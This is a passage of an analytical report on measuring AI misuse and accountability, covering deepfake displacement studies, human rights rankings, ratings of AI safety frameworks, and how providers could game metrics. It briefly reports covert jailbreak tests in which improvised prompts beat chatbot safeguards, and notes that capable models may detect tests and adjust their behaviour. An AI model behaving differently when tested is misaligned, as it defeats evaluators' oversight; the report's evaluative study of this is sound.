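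They used a method called synthetic control. Each site has sections for deepfakes and sections for other pornography. For each deepfake section, the researchers combined the other sections into a weighted average whose weekly posts matched it as closely as possible before the law passed. If Y_j(t) is the number of posts in comparison section j in week t, the estimate of what would have happened without the law and the closure is

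Ŷ(t) = Σ w_j × Y_j(t),

where the weights w_j are never negative and add up to one. The estimated effect is the actual number of posts minus Ŷ(t).

To see whether the difference could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each comparison section as though the law had targeted it. If the deepfake section departs furthest from its prediction among all 27 sections, the p-value is 1/27, or about 0.04.

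| Site and section | Average posts per week above or below prediction | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 0.100 |

The 4chan figure is the largest, but with only ten sections the p-value could not have been lower than 0.1. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts there, and 86.1 per cent requested fake explicit images of real people.

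Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro write that the law's passage caused some of these increases, but the evidence is too weak to show that. On Website A the rise began in mid-March, around a British compliance deadline and well before the vote. 4chan was offline for much of the second half of April. AI image tools were also improving, which could have made deepfakes grow faster than other pornography even without the law. It is safer to conclude that the law and the closure together produced no visible fall on these sites.

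The increases also look too large to come only from people who left MrDeepfakes. That site averaged about 130 posts a week over seven years (48,734 in total), and Website A alone gained 737. MrDeepfakes may have been busier than its average when it closed, but the comparison suggests that activity grew as well as moved to other sites.

### Where blocked users go

Earlier closures suggest that some misuse moves to other sites. According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum. After Congress passed laws against sex trafficking in 2018 and two large advertising sites closed, advertisements for commercial sex rose again within months, and offshore sites gained visitors. But research on bans has produced mixed results, and some bans have reduced abusive activity on the platform that imposed them.

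People who want sexual deepfakes can find models for making them in public repositories. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes studies that found explicit image models there. Such models can depict a specific person from as few as 20 photographs.

Displacement to other tools is unlikely to be complete. Fontana and colleagues explain that people who wanted to make and spread a fake used to have to find a tool, find a photograph, generate the image and post it somewhere. Grok combined these four steps into a single public reply. The fourteenfold rise in Grok's images at New Year suggests that many users joined in because it was so easy. Someone who typed a request on impulse may not bother to install a model, so restricting the X account probably prevented a good deal of casual abuse, even if determined users switched to other tools.

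According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), the EU's ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December 2026. The ban gives researchers another change with a known date to study, and they could use countries outside the EU as a comparison group. Only researchers who were already collecting data in November can make full use of it.

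### Whether outcome measures are fair

Providers have a serious objection to being judged by such figures, which depend partly on things they don't control. Microsoft did not choose whom the Israeli military arrested or start the war that increased the military's use of the data. A provider can improve its safeguards and still see more harm because more attackers arrive. The largest provider will also tend to appear in the most cases, however careful it is. xAI's terms also make users responsible for what they create with Grok.

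The objection is weaker for Grok than for Microsoft. AI Forensics notes that users did not have to get around any safeguard, since simple requests were enough, and argues that xAI could have foreseen the misuse. The company also had some influence over how many people asked, since the surge followed a post by its owner.

Even where the objection is sound, it concerns blame, and outcome figures can also test whether a process indicator can be trusted. In October 2026 Ofcom, the British media regulator, found that X was reviewing user reports of suspected hate and terrorist content faster but doubted how effectively X was taking down illegal material, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*. If faster reviews repeatedly fail to reduce the amount of illegal content that people see, regulators should stop treating review speed as a sign of safety,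 and they can do so without deciding who is at fault.

Rates can remove some of the unfairness. Suppose attempts at misuse rise from 1,000 to 2,000 and successful ones from 100 to 120. Harm has grown by a fifth, but the success rate has fallen from 10 to 6 per cent, so the safeguards may well have improved. The provider should publish both figures, because the number of successful attempts matters to victims and the success rate is a better measure of the provider's own work. For public image requests, outsiders can estimate the number of attempts by sampling. For fraud and surveillance they usually can't, so the provider would need to supply an estimate that someone else can check.

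Rates can measure misuse only when it is common enough to count, as it was on Grok. The Microsoft case produced no rate, but it showed that a contractual ban and a review that found nothing were poor evidence of what the customer was doing.

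## What company rankings measure

Company rankings are published comparisons that score companies against a list of indicators, mostly using what the companies disclose. Many investors who want to compare a hundred companies use rankings because they can't investigate each one in depth. The Guardian and its partners needed leaked documents and 11 sources to find out what one customer was doing with Microsoft's cloud. The UN human rights office refused to rank countries, but several organisations rank companies, and some now rank AI developers.

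One of the most detailed company rankings is the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, first published in 2017. It does not cover AI services, but its several years of results make it possible to ask what a rising score means.

### How the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark works

The benchmark covers five sectors where the risk to people is high: food and agriculture, clothing, extractives (mining, oil and gas), electronics manufacturing and car making. Researchers read each company's public documents and draft an assessment. The company can then comment, ask questions and send more evidence before receiving its final scorecard.

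The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Methodology for the 2026 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* (2024) divides 100 points among seven areas. Each area has several indicators, and each indicator has two to six requirements that a company either meets or doesn't. An indicator's score is the share of its requirements that the company meets, and all indicators within an area count equally:

total score = sum over areas of (area weight × average indicator score in that area).

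One indicator in the ranking covers Principle 20 of the UN's Guiding Principles, under which companies should track whether their response to harm is effective. It is worth 3 points out of 100, because five indicators split the 15 points for due diligence equally. A company that never checks whether its actions work can lose at most 3 points on this indicator, fewer than it would lose for having no policy commitments.

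Another 20 points are for how the company responds to serious allegations, which the researchers collect from press articles and other outside sources. They score whether the company responded publicly, investigated and provided a remedy, judging mainly from what it publishes. The points are for the response, so they don't depend directly on how many people were harmed.

### The results from 2018 to 2023

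The World Benchmarking Alliance's *The state of play on business and human rights* (2024) compares the first and most recent assessments of 244 companies, using 96 requirements that stayed comparable between 2018 and 2023. It found that 64 per cent of the companies improved, while 36 per cent stayed the same or got worse. About half of those that improved gained 10 percentage points or less, and only 9 per cent of all companies gained more than 20.

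| Area | Weight in the 2024 method | Requirements met, latest assessment | Change since first assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy commitments | 5% | 38% | +6 points |
| Board-level accountability | 5% | 21% | +7 points |
| Management systems and culture | 15% | 30% | +7 points |
| Due diligence | 15% | 25% | +4 points |
| Remedy and complaints | 20% | 28% | +6 points |
| Practices that prevent harm | 20% | 15% | +4 points |
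| Response to serious allegations | 20% | Not compared | Not compared |

Companies score best on promises and worst on practices such as paying a living wage. The same gap appears within single topics, such as complaint channels. The share of companies with a channel for outside individuals and communities rose from 41 to 66 per cent, which should help people in the dissidents' position. But the share that published details such as response times fell to 14 per cent, and the share that explained how users had helped design or assess the channel fell from 8 to 6 per cent.

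In the 2026 edition, 80 per cent of companies improved on their previous assessment, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance. Car makers gained 16 points but remained the lowest-scoring sector, meeting 44 per cent of requirements. Three-quarters of boards reviewed their company's human rights strategy, up from 47 per cent.

These results aren't comparable with the earlier ones, for two reasons. First, the World Benchmarking Alliance (2026) selected 105 companies that had performed well relative to others in their sector. Second, the scoring had changed. Previously, a company had to meet all of an indicator's basic requirements before it could earn points for the advanced ones. Now each requirement counts separately, so a company that had met an advanced requirement but missed a basic one could gain points without changing anything. Unless the researchers rescored the older assessments,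 the new scoring may explain some of the improvement.

The third reason matters most. The 2026 edition scored only the first five areas in the table and left out practices and serious allegations. The Italian energy company Eni came first with 94.4 out of 100, but those five areas are worth only 60 points in the full method. Eni (2026) described a place in the top tenth as an objective in its 2025 strategic plan, so at least some companies care a good deal about how they rank.

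### Better conduct or better disclosure

Nine in ten of the fastest-improving companies had answered the researchers' queries at least twice. The World Benchmarking Alliance sees this as evidence that engaging with companies speeds up their progress. It may be right, since a manager who has to explain why the company has no complaint channel might set one up.

Answering the researchers' queries improves a company's disclosure, because the company can point to a document they missed and learn what they will accept. For example, a policy earns credit if the company "commits to respect" a right, but not if it "strives to ensure" that people's rights are respected, so a company could gain credit just by rewording its policy.

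A company can raise its score a lot by publishing evidence of what it already does. A company that meets 40 of the 96 requirements in practice but has published evidence for only 20 of them scores 21 per cent. If it publishes evidence for another ten, its score rises to 31 per cent, although nothing has changed for its workers or neighbours. That gain would put it among the 32 per cent of companies that improved by more than 10 points.

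The nine-in-ten figure also lacks a comparison. If nine in ten of the slowest-improving companies had also answered twice, answering would not help identify which companies improve. The direction of cause is uncertain too, since a company that has made progress has more reason to reply.

Investors' influence is equally hard to isolate. Companies that investors approached through the Investor Alliance for Human Rights improved 15 per cent faster than others. But the investors had chosen companies with a score of zero on due diligence, and a company at zero can only stay there or rise. An earlier campaign seems to have had less effect. In March 2020, investors managing over $4.5 trillion wrote to 95 companies that had scored zero the year before. According to the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark (2020), 79 of them still scored zero that year, though they had only a few months to respond.

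The researchers' most ambitious finding is that improvement in management systems, such as assigning responsibility and training staff, predicts improvement in other areas. It accounts for 47 per cent of the variance in that improvement, a correlation of about 0.69. With 244 companies, a correlation this strong is very unlikely to be due to chance.

It could still be due to disclosure, because both sides of the comparison come mainly from company documents. Suppose a company hires someone to write a thorough human rights report. The report will describe the company's training and its due diligence, and both scores will rise together. To see how large this effect could be, write a company's improvement in the two areas as

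X = D + e₁ and Y = D + e₂,

where D is the part that comes from better disclosure and e₁ and e₂ are everything else. If D is the only thing the two have in common, and it makes up 69 per cent of the variance of each, then their correlation is also 0.69 and the share of variance explained is 0.69², or about 47 per cent. Management systems would then appear to drive progress even if they had no effect. This is an extreme case, and it would be surprising if training and clear responsibility did nothing. But the regression can't tell the two explanations apart.

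Similar doubts apply to the finding that due diligence laws work. In countries with such laws, 29 per cent of companies showed that they acted on risks in their supply chains, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere. Laws can change what companies do, but they often also require companies to publish more. To tell what companies do from what they publish, researchers would need evidence that doesn't come from the companies, such as a survey of what their suppliers' workers are paid.

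### Efforts and effects

O'Connor and Labowitz (2017), in *Putting the “S” in ESG*, examined 12 frameworks for judging how companies treat people, including the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark. They sorted 1,753 indicators into efforts, such as policies, training and audits, and effects, which are the results of those efforts. In the UN's terms, efforts cover structural and process indicators, and effects are roughly outcome indicators.

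Of the indicators in the frameworks, 92 per cent measured efforts and 8 per cent measured effects. Even the 8 per cent probably overstates how much the frameworks reveal about harm, because the effects included the number of jobs created and the diversity of senior managers.

In the six rankings designed by human rights specialists, only 2 per cent of indicators measured effects, the lowest share, compared with half of those used by the financial data company Bloomberg. O'Connor and Labowitz suggest that the specialists depend on what companies publish, while investors' data providers can get more information from companies. The specialists' rankings covered a wider range of rights, so investors had to choose between broader coverage and more measurement of effects.

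Nearly half of the indicators (46 per cent) rewarded companies for disclosing something. For one of these, Ranking Digital Rights, which compares internet and telecoms companies, gives credit to companies that clearly disclose whether they share each type of user information they collect. A company could earn the same credit for disclosing that it shares all of this information with advertisers as for disclosing that it shares none.

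### Highly ranked companies and serious harm

If rankings mostly measure efforts, we should expect some highly ranked companies to do serious harm. In *De-contextualized Corporate Human Rights Benchmarks*, Maher criticises rankings because highly ranked companies can face serious complaints from the communities around their operations. *Ranking for human rights?*, a case study of the benchmark, also reports Maher's warning that investors who rely on rankings may unknowingly fund harmful practices.

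The mining company Rio Tinto is the best-known example. It scored 76 per cent in 2018 and 2019, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Global human rights body tears strips off Rio over cave blasts*, which placed it among the top companies in the ranking. In May 2020, with the state government's approval, it destroyed two sacred Aboriginal caves at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia to expand a mine. Thirty-five Aboriginal and human rights groups asked the benchmark's publisher to strip Rio Tinto of its ranking. The publisher kept the score but added a statement about the destruction.

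Rio Tinto came third in the 2026 edition, with 90 points overall and full marks for remedy and complaints. Its procedures may well have improved since 2020, but the 2026 edition did not score serious allegations, so the ranking doesn't show how the company has dealt with any new ones.

The benchmark handled another mining company, Vale, differently. In January 2019, a dam at Vale's mine in Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people. Vale had scored relatively well the year before, and the benchmark removed its scores from the ranking and the published data. Not wanting to present Vale as a good performer was understandable, but the removal also discarded some of the best evidence about whether a high score means a lower risk of disaster. Comparing scores with deaths in the remaining data would make the ranking look more accurate than it was.

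Two companies are too few to show how often this happens. The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark found that 104 of the 229 companies it assessed in 2020, including some of the highest scorers, faced at least one serious allegation. The companies provided a remedy that satisfied the victims in only 4 per cent of cases. In 2022 and 2023, companies provided some remedy in 16 per cent of cases, but the method had changed, so this may not be an improvement.

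The allegations also do not show that high scorers are worse than others. Large, famous companies attract more journalists and campaigners, and they may also publish more and therefore score higher. A fair test would compare companies of similar size and visibility in the same industry.

### The case for ranking companies

Supporters of rankings can reasonably answer that disclosure is a first step. Nobody can hold a company to a policy it hasn't published, or use a complaint channel they don't know exists. By 2023, 44 per cent of the companies had committed to the UN's Guiding Principles or a similar international standard, up 18 percentage points since their first assessment. Campaigners can now quote those commitments back to them.

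Investors also use the results. A group of 265 financial institutions managing $35 trillion uses data from a related ranking, the Social Benchmark, to track companies' progress on human rights. Investors can ask a company why it scored zero, and that concrete question may be useful even if the score is a poor measure of harm.

The benchmark's staff have described the results as "a proxy for good human rights management" and not an absolute measure of performance, and have warned that a zero may only mean that they found no public information. On that description, the scores have reasonable construct validity as a measure of how well a company documents its management of human rights. They are much less valid as a measure of whether people are safe from the company, which is what many readers will take a human rights ranking to mean.

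A further defence, that newer editions give more weight to practice, is partly true. In 2020, practices and serious allegations together made up 40 per cent of the full score. A 2021 revision raised their share to 45 per cent, and the 2024 method returned it to 40, partly by moving some practices to another area. The 2026 edition left out both the practices and the serious allegations areas.

KnowTheChain, a ranking that focuses on forced labour, seems to have gone further. O'Connor and Labowitz found that in 2017 all its indicators measured efforts. Cole (2026) reports in *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us* that its method now places more emphasis on practice, and that its highest scorers disclose how they investigate and remedy harm. American food and drink companies averaged only 17 out of 100. A company can disclose a remedy without any worker confirming that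 she received it, but the disclosure gives journalists and unions a specific claim to check.

### Scoring AI companies' promises

The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark scores companies on how they make their products. It excludes the end use of information technology, so its scores do not measure misuse by customers. When the benchmark's publisher revised the method in 2021, some people asked for it to include what happens after a sale, but the publisher declined. An electronics company could lose points for forced labour at a supplier, but not for selling surveillance equipment to a security agency that tracks dissidents.

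In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers. In these documents, a company explains how it will manage catastrophic risks, such as users building biological weapons with its models. The researchers used 65 criteria, most of them drawn from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published their reasons for every score.

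Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 and a median of 18. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, so low scores are unsurprising. But a company that adopted the best existing provision from any competitor on each point would score 54 per cent, so the companies could score much higher without devising new provisions.

On safeguards against misuse, no company scored above 50 per cent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 40, and the others between 10 and 30. Some of the detailed results bear directly on whether anyone could tell if these safeguards work:

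| Does the framework provide for this? | Highest score |
|---|---|
| A measurable target, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate | 10% |
| Proof that the safeguards meet the company's own thresholds | 25% |
| Outside verification that they are sufficient | 25% |

Only OpenAI and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, described a process for outside verification, and both left themselves free not to use it. If a company set no measurable target, testers could not clearly show that it had failed, even with full access.

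Some frameworks also allow companies to weaken their safeguards if competitors' safeguards are weak. Anthropic's and OpenAI's have clauses under which the company may judge its own risk by how much it adds to the risk from what others already offer. This makes some sense because blocked users can move to a competitor. But if every company has such a clause, they can all lower their standards by pointing to one another.

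Stelling and colleagues say they assessed written commitments. A company could earn a high score by setting thresholds, even if they were too lax. It could also score well and then break its commitments. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests. The researchers work at SaferAI and disclose that it helped G42, which ranked third, write its framework.

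### What other AI ratings count

Most other ratings of AI companies also look mainly at commitments and disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scores how much developers publish about their models, including training data, computing power and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The 2025 edition used different indicators and added companies, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the same companies became more secretive.

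The AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, is broader. Independent experts grade companies in six domains, including governance, safety frameworks and the results of published safety tests. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+.

Ranking Digital Rights scores companies' public commitments and policies on their users' privacy and freedom of expression. The World Benchmarking Alliance ranks 14 large technology companies and 12 telecoms companies on the same subjects. These rankings could help a dissident who uses a chatbot and worries that the police will demand her conversations. They don't cover the risk to her when the police are the customer, because she is then not the user whose rights the rankings assess.

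| Rating | Structural (commitment) | Process (effort) | Outcome (result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Written thresholds, promised safeguards, named risk officers | Tests and audits, but only as promises | None |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Published policies | Publication of information about data, models and use | None, since credit is for publishing a figure, whatever it is |
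| AI Safety Index | Governance and frameworks | Safety research and testing | Test results, which come closest |
| Ranking Digital Rights | Policies on privacy and expression | Disclosure of how the company handles users' data | Few, if any |

None of these ratings measures how many people a company's customers have harmed, because nobody knows the number. A provider could therefore move to the top of several lists while its customers harmed more people.

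The ratings also differ on which companies are doing well. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21 and 20 per cent. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5, and the AI Safety Index also ranked Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues explain that the other ratings include things like safety research, while theirs covers only the content of the frameworks.

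The ranking combines the two companies' scores on four dimensions, weighted equally. A small change in the weights would be enough to reverse the companies' order.

| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Average | Average with treatment counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% | 22% |

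Safeguards against misuse fall under the "treating risks" dimension. Someone who cared mostly about those safeguards could reasonably give that dimension double weight, which would put Google DeepMind ahead. A difference of one or two points between companies is therefore weak evidence of which one is safer.

### Do the ranks match what happened?

A rating would be more convincing if highly rated companies also did better in tests. The US Government Accountability Office's covert test covered four companies that Stelling and colleagues also scored: Anthropic (34 per cent), OpenAI (33), Google DeepMind (20) and xAI (16). The safeguards of all four failed, so the results can't be used to check whether companies with higher scores do better.

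More detailed results for four companies would not help much, because a test ranking unrelated to the ratings would still match them perfectly one time in 24.

In Riegler and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o was much easier to misuse than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The two companies' framework scores, which are one point apart, did not reflect this difference. GPT-4o was about a year older, so the difference may be due more to age than to company policy.

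The ratings match some records of harm but not others. xAI had the lowest score for treating risks, at 5 per cent, and within weeks of the ratings Grok was producing millions of sexualised images of real people. But Microsoft had the third-highest score, at 28 per cent, in the year that the Guardian revealed how Unit 8200 was using its cloud. Neither case is a proper test of the ratings, because the frameworks were designed for catastrophic risks, not fake nudes or phone surveillance.

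To detect a correlation r with an 80 per cent chance of success at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need about

n = 3 + (2.8 / z)² companies, where z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].

Reliably detecting a moderately strong correlation of 0.5 (z = 0.55) would require about 29 companies, but only 12 had published frameworks to score. With 12, researchers could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.73 or higher, and they would still need comparable results for every company. The available data therefore can't show whether better-rated AI companies prevent more misuse.

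Testing several versions of each company's models would give more data points, but they would not be independent, since the same staff and policies shape all the versions. Following each company over time would be more informative, because it would show whether safeguards became harder to defeat after the company's framework improved.

### Rating rules and results separately

Governments face a similar problem with money laundering. Criminals hide it, banks have to look for it among millions of ordinary payments, and nobody knows how much there is. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, gives countries two sets of ratings. The technical compliance ratings cover whether a country has the laws and institutions that the body's 40 recommendations require. The effectiveness ratings cover how far the country achieves 11 outcomes, such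 as preventing criminals from hiding behind companies. Assessors visit the country and question officials and banks, and the country has to demonstrate its results.

The two ratings can differ greatly. In its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022), the Task Force found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Their results were much weaker. For example, 52 per cent of the 120 countries and territories assessed had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9 per cent were effective at it. If all the effective ones also had adequate laws, about one in six of those with adequate laws were effective.

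A combined score would have hidden this. A country with 90 points for its laws and 10 for its results would average 50, the same as a country with 50 for each. The first needs to enforce the laws it has, while the second may need better laws as well.

The Task Force's effectiveness ratings don't fully measure outcomes. Much of the evidence consists of investigations, prosecutions and confiscated money, which the UN human rights office would probably call process indicators. More confiscations could mean better policing or more laundering, just as more bans could mean better detection or more misuse. But the assessors at least ask for evidence that the laws are having an effect, and a country can't make up for missing evidence by passing another law.

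Raters of AI companies could also score commitments and results separately. One rating would cover a company's written commitments, as Stelling and colleagues' does now. The other would cover results, such as the share of undercover testers who obtained forbidden help before losing their accounts. In late 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI would have led the first rating, and the second would have had almost no data. To rate results, raters would need more than documents. AI companies would have to give them access to internal records, much as governments have agreed to let in the Task Force's assessors. For the undercover tests, raters could buy ordinary subscriptions, as the Government Accountability Office did.

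## How the measures are gamed and how they can be checked

If raters score AI companies on results, the companies will have a reason to improve those results, possibly in ways that prevent no misuse. The British government had this kind of trouble in the 1980s, when it tried to control inflation with targets for the money supply. The economist Charles Goodhart drew a general law from the failure. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports the law as saying that a pattern in the data usually breaks down once someone tries to use it for control. People behave differently when they know their data will be used to control them, so the data no longer mean what they used to.

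Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in the 1970s, is that the more an organisation relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number and distort the work it is supposed to monitor. Suppose an AI provider starts paying bonuses for banned accounts. The ban count becomes a worse guide to how much misuse the provider catches, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Under Campbell's law, the bonuses may also lead investigators to drop a difficult inquiry into a security agency because they could ban a thousand spam accounts in the same time.

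People use "gaming" for three different things. The first is honest improvement on the measure alone, where a provider does the work being counted but neglects other work. The second is selective definition or reporting, where every published figure is true but the provider has chosen what to count or show. The third is falsification, where the figures are wrong and someone at the company knows it. An auditor who compares published figures with the provider's records can catch falsification, but will probably pass a provider that has neglected uncounted work or picked a convenient definition.

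### Hospital targets in England

From 2001, the Department of Health gave every public health care organisation in England a yearly rating of zero to three stars, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers whose organisations did badly faced public shaming and a higher risk of dismissal. Bevan and Hood compared the improvements these organisations reported with what inspectors, auditors and doctors found.

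| Target | Reported improvement | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients should spend no more than 4 hours in the department | The share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them in time |
| Ambulances should reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | The worst services managed about 40% in 1999–2000 and nearly 70% in 2002–03 | A third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times |
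| Nobody should wait more than 12 months for a planned admission | Almost nobody did by March 2003 | Spot checks found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at 3 of 41 organisations |

Some of the improvement was almost certainly real. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, and in March 2003 the share of waiting patients who had waited over a year was 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. In surveys of emergency patients in England, the share who said they had been through the department in under four hours also rose, from 69 per cent in 2002–03 to 77 per cent in 2004–05. But the official figure for 2004–05 was 96 per cent. Patients may misremember how long they waited, though probably not by enough to explain a 19-point gap.

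The worst damage came when hospitals reported their figures honestly but improved only what was measured. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Other hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits.

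Managers could also exploit how terms were defined. Where the rules said that an emergency patient must be in a bed within 12 hours, some staff put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent across ambulance services. This range makes the services' results hard to compare, but it doesn't prove bad faith, because the rules were ambiguous.

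The number of ambulance responses normally declines gradually from one minute to the next, but investigators found a spike at eight minutes at some services. This strongly suggests that someone had changed times between eight and nine minutes to just under eight. An auditor could look for a similar spike in the records of an AI provider that promises to review every alert within 24 hours. A spike wouldn't prove falsification, because staff may also hurry to finish before a deadline, as may have happened in emergency departments, where waits peaked at four hours.

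Nobody knows how common the gaming was. The studies that Bevan and Hood cite found it in 7 to 33 per cent of organisations. The lowest figure comes from a study in which three of 41 organisations had deliberately misreported, and with so small a sample the true share could be from about 2 to 20 per cent. The government did not systematically audit the figures behind the ratings, a gap that Bevan and Hood call the "audit hole". They add that a suspicious observer might think the government preferred not to look, since evidence of gaming would have cast doubt on its successes.

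### Easy bans and familiar attacks

An AI provider can increase its ban count by concentrating on accounts that are easy to ban. For example, an investigator might spend a week uncovering five accounts that belong to a spyware firm, or a day writing a rule that bans 50,000 dormant spam accounts. The rule would add 10,000 times as many bans to the total, even if the spam accounts had never harmed anyone. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 may include many easy ones, since the total mixes misuse with sign-ups from unsupported countries. But there is no evidence that Anthropic was trying to raise its total, and nobody has shown that any other AI provider has done so.

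Attack success rates fall when a provider tunes its safeguards to tests it already knows. In the US Government Accountability Office's covert test, published prompts failed on all four chatbots and improvised ones worked on all four, which is the pattern such tuning would produce. A test using only the published prompts would have given every company an attack success rate of zero. This doesn't show that the companies were trying to improve their test scores, because a responsible provider would also block published jailbreaks first. Test results can also be misleading because increasingly capable models can detect that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, as Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*.

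The best-documented case of tuning to a test comes from social media. In 2024 Japanese regulators were angry about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta, which owns both, feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Meta's staff noticed that the regulators were judging the company by searching its Ad Library, a public database of advertisements. According to a Reuters investigation (republished by Carrier Management, 2025) based on internal documents, the staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names Japanese users searched for, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. Soon they were going days without finding any. A Japanese legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the rule.

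Meta later built keyword lists for other countries to "mimic what regulators may search for". Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said this was not misleading, because the company removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. That is partly fair, since removing the advertisements does not falsify the regulators' count, but it can improve the count far more than it reduces scams. If 10,000 scam advertisements are running and the regulators' keywords find 500 of them, deleting those 500 reduces the count to zero but the number of scams by only 5 per cent. The documents also describe the aim as making scams "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists.

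### Narrow definitions and closed cases

Measured prevalence falls when a provider narrows its definition of misuse. In late 2024, Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people in the country. Meta's staff decided that only 23 per cent broke its rules and that the rest broke the spirit of the rules but not the letter, according to the Reuters stories collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The scams outside the rules included fake concert tickets and job advertisements from people posing as large technology companies. A prevalence estimate based on Meta's rules would have counted about 34 of the 146. The documents don't suggest that Meta wrote its rules narrowly to lower the estimate, but the effect would be the same.

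Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI regularly publishes the prevalence of misuse, so although an AI provider could game that number, none has been shown to do so. But Stelling and colleagues found that some AI companies had weakened commitments in their safety frameworks between versions without a clear justification. The companies often kept no public log of changes, so outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a lower standard.

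Prevalence in one country can also fall because the misuse has moved. After Taiwan and Singapore made Meta verify advertisers, scam advertisements there fell by as much as 29 per cent in the company's own tests. But Meta's systems showed the blocked advertisements more often in other countries, and the harm would move with them, according to one internal document. An AI provider that checked customers' identities strictly in one country could produce the same effect if scammers signed up from elsewhere.

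A provider can easily improve its response times by closing hard cases early. Suppose it gets 100 alerts a week, of which 80 take an hour to resolve and 20 take ten days. It resolves 80 per cent within a day, and the average time is about two days. If staff mark the 20 hard cases as "inconclusive" after an hour, the share resolved within a day rises to 100 per cent and the average time falls to one hour. The hard cases probably include any security agency whose requests look like market research, so the provider may miss the misuse that matters most.

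A provider could also start the clock when an employee opens an alert instead of when the software raises it. English ambulance services had a similar ambiguity about when their eight-minute response time began. There is no public evidence that an AI provider has closed cases early or moved the start of the clock. Ofcom found that X was reviewing reports faster, while its removal of illegal material remained in doubt. That is consistent with such a problem but has other possible explanations.

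### Making it hard to complain

Reported incidents fall when victims find complaining difficult or pointless. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of them. In one case, scammers took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force. Meta took about a month or more to take the account down, and she estimated that she and her friends had reported it more than 100 times by then. In the meantime, the scammers defrauded at least four of her military colleagues.

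Meta has cited a 58 per cent fall over 18 months in user reports of scam advertisements as a sign of progress. Scam advertising may well have fallen, since the company says it removed 134 million pieces of it in 2025. But users may also have stopped reporting scams after seeing Meta ignore their reports, and the number of reports isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The European Commission has separately made a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram make it too hard to report illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. Their reporting tools seem to impose unnecessary steps and use deceptive designs, according to RTÉ. Meta denies breaking the law and says it has changed its reporting tools, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Nobody has shown that an AI provider has obstructed complaints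 to keep its figures low. A provider would have little need to, because most people harmed by its customers don't know which provider to complain to.

### Measures that pull against each other

One remedy for gaming is to publish each measure with a second one that would get worse if the provider gamed the first. For example, a provider could raise its ban count by banning people on weak evidence, but the number of successful appeals should then rise too.

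| Measure | Paired measure | What the pair can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | Successful appeals, and wrongful bans in a random sample | Bans on weak evidence |
| Attack success rate on known tests | Attack success rate on new tests of similar difficulty | Tuning to the known tests |
| Prevalence under the provider's rules | Share of harmful cases from outsiders that fall outside the rules | A narrow definition |
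| Share of alerts closed within a day | Share of closed alerts that an independent reviewer would reopen | Closing hard cases early |
| Complaints received | Share of test complaints that reach a member of staff | Obstacles to complaining |

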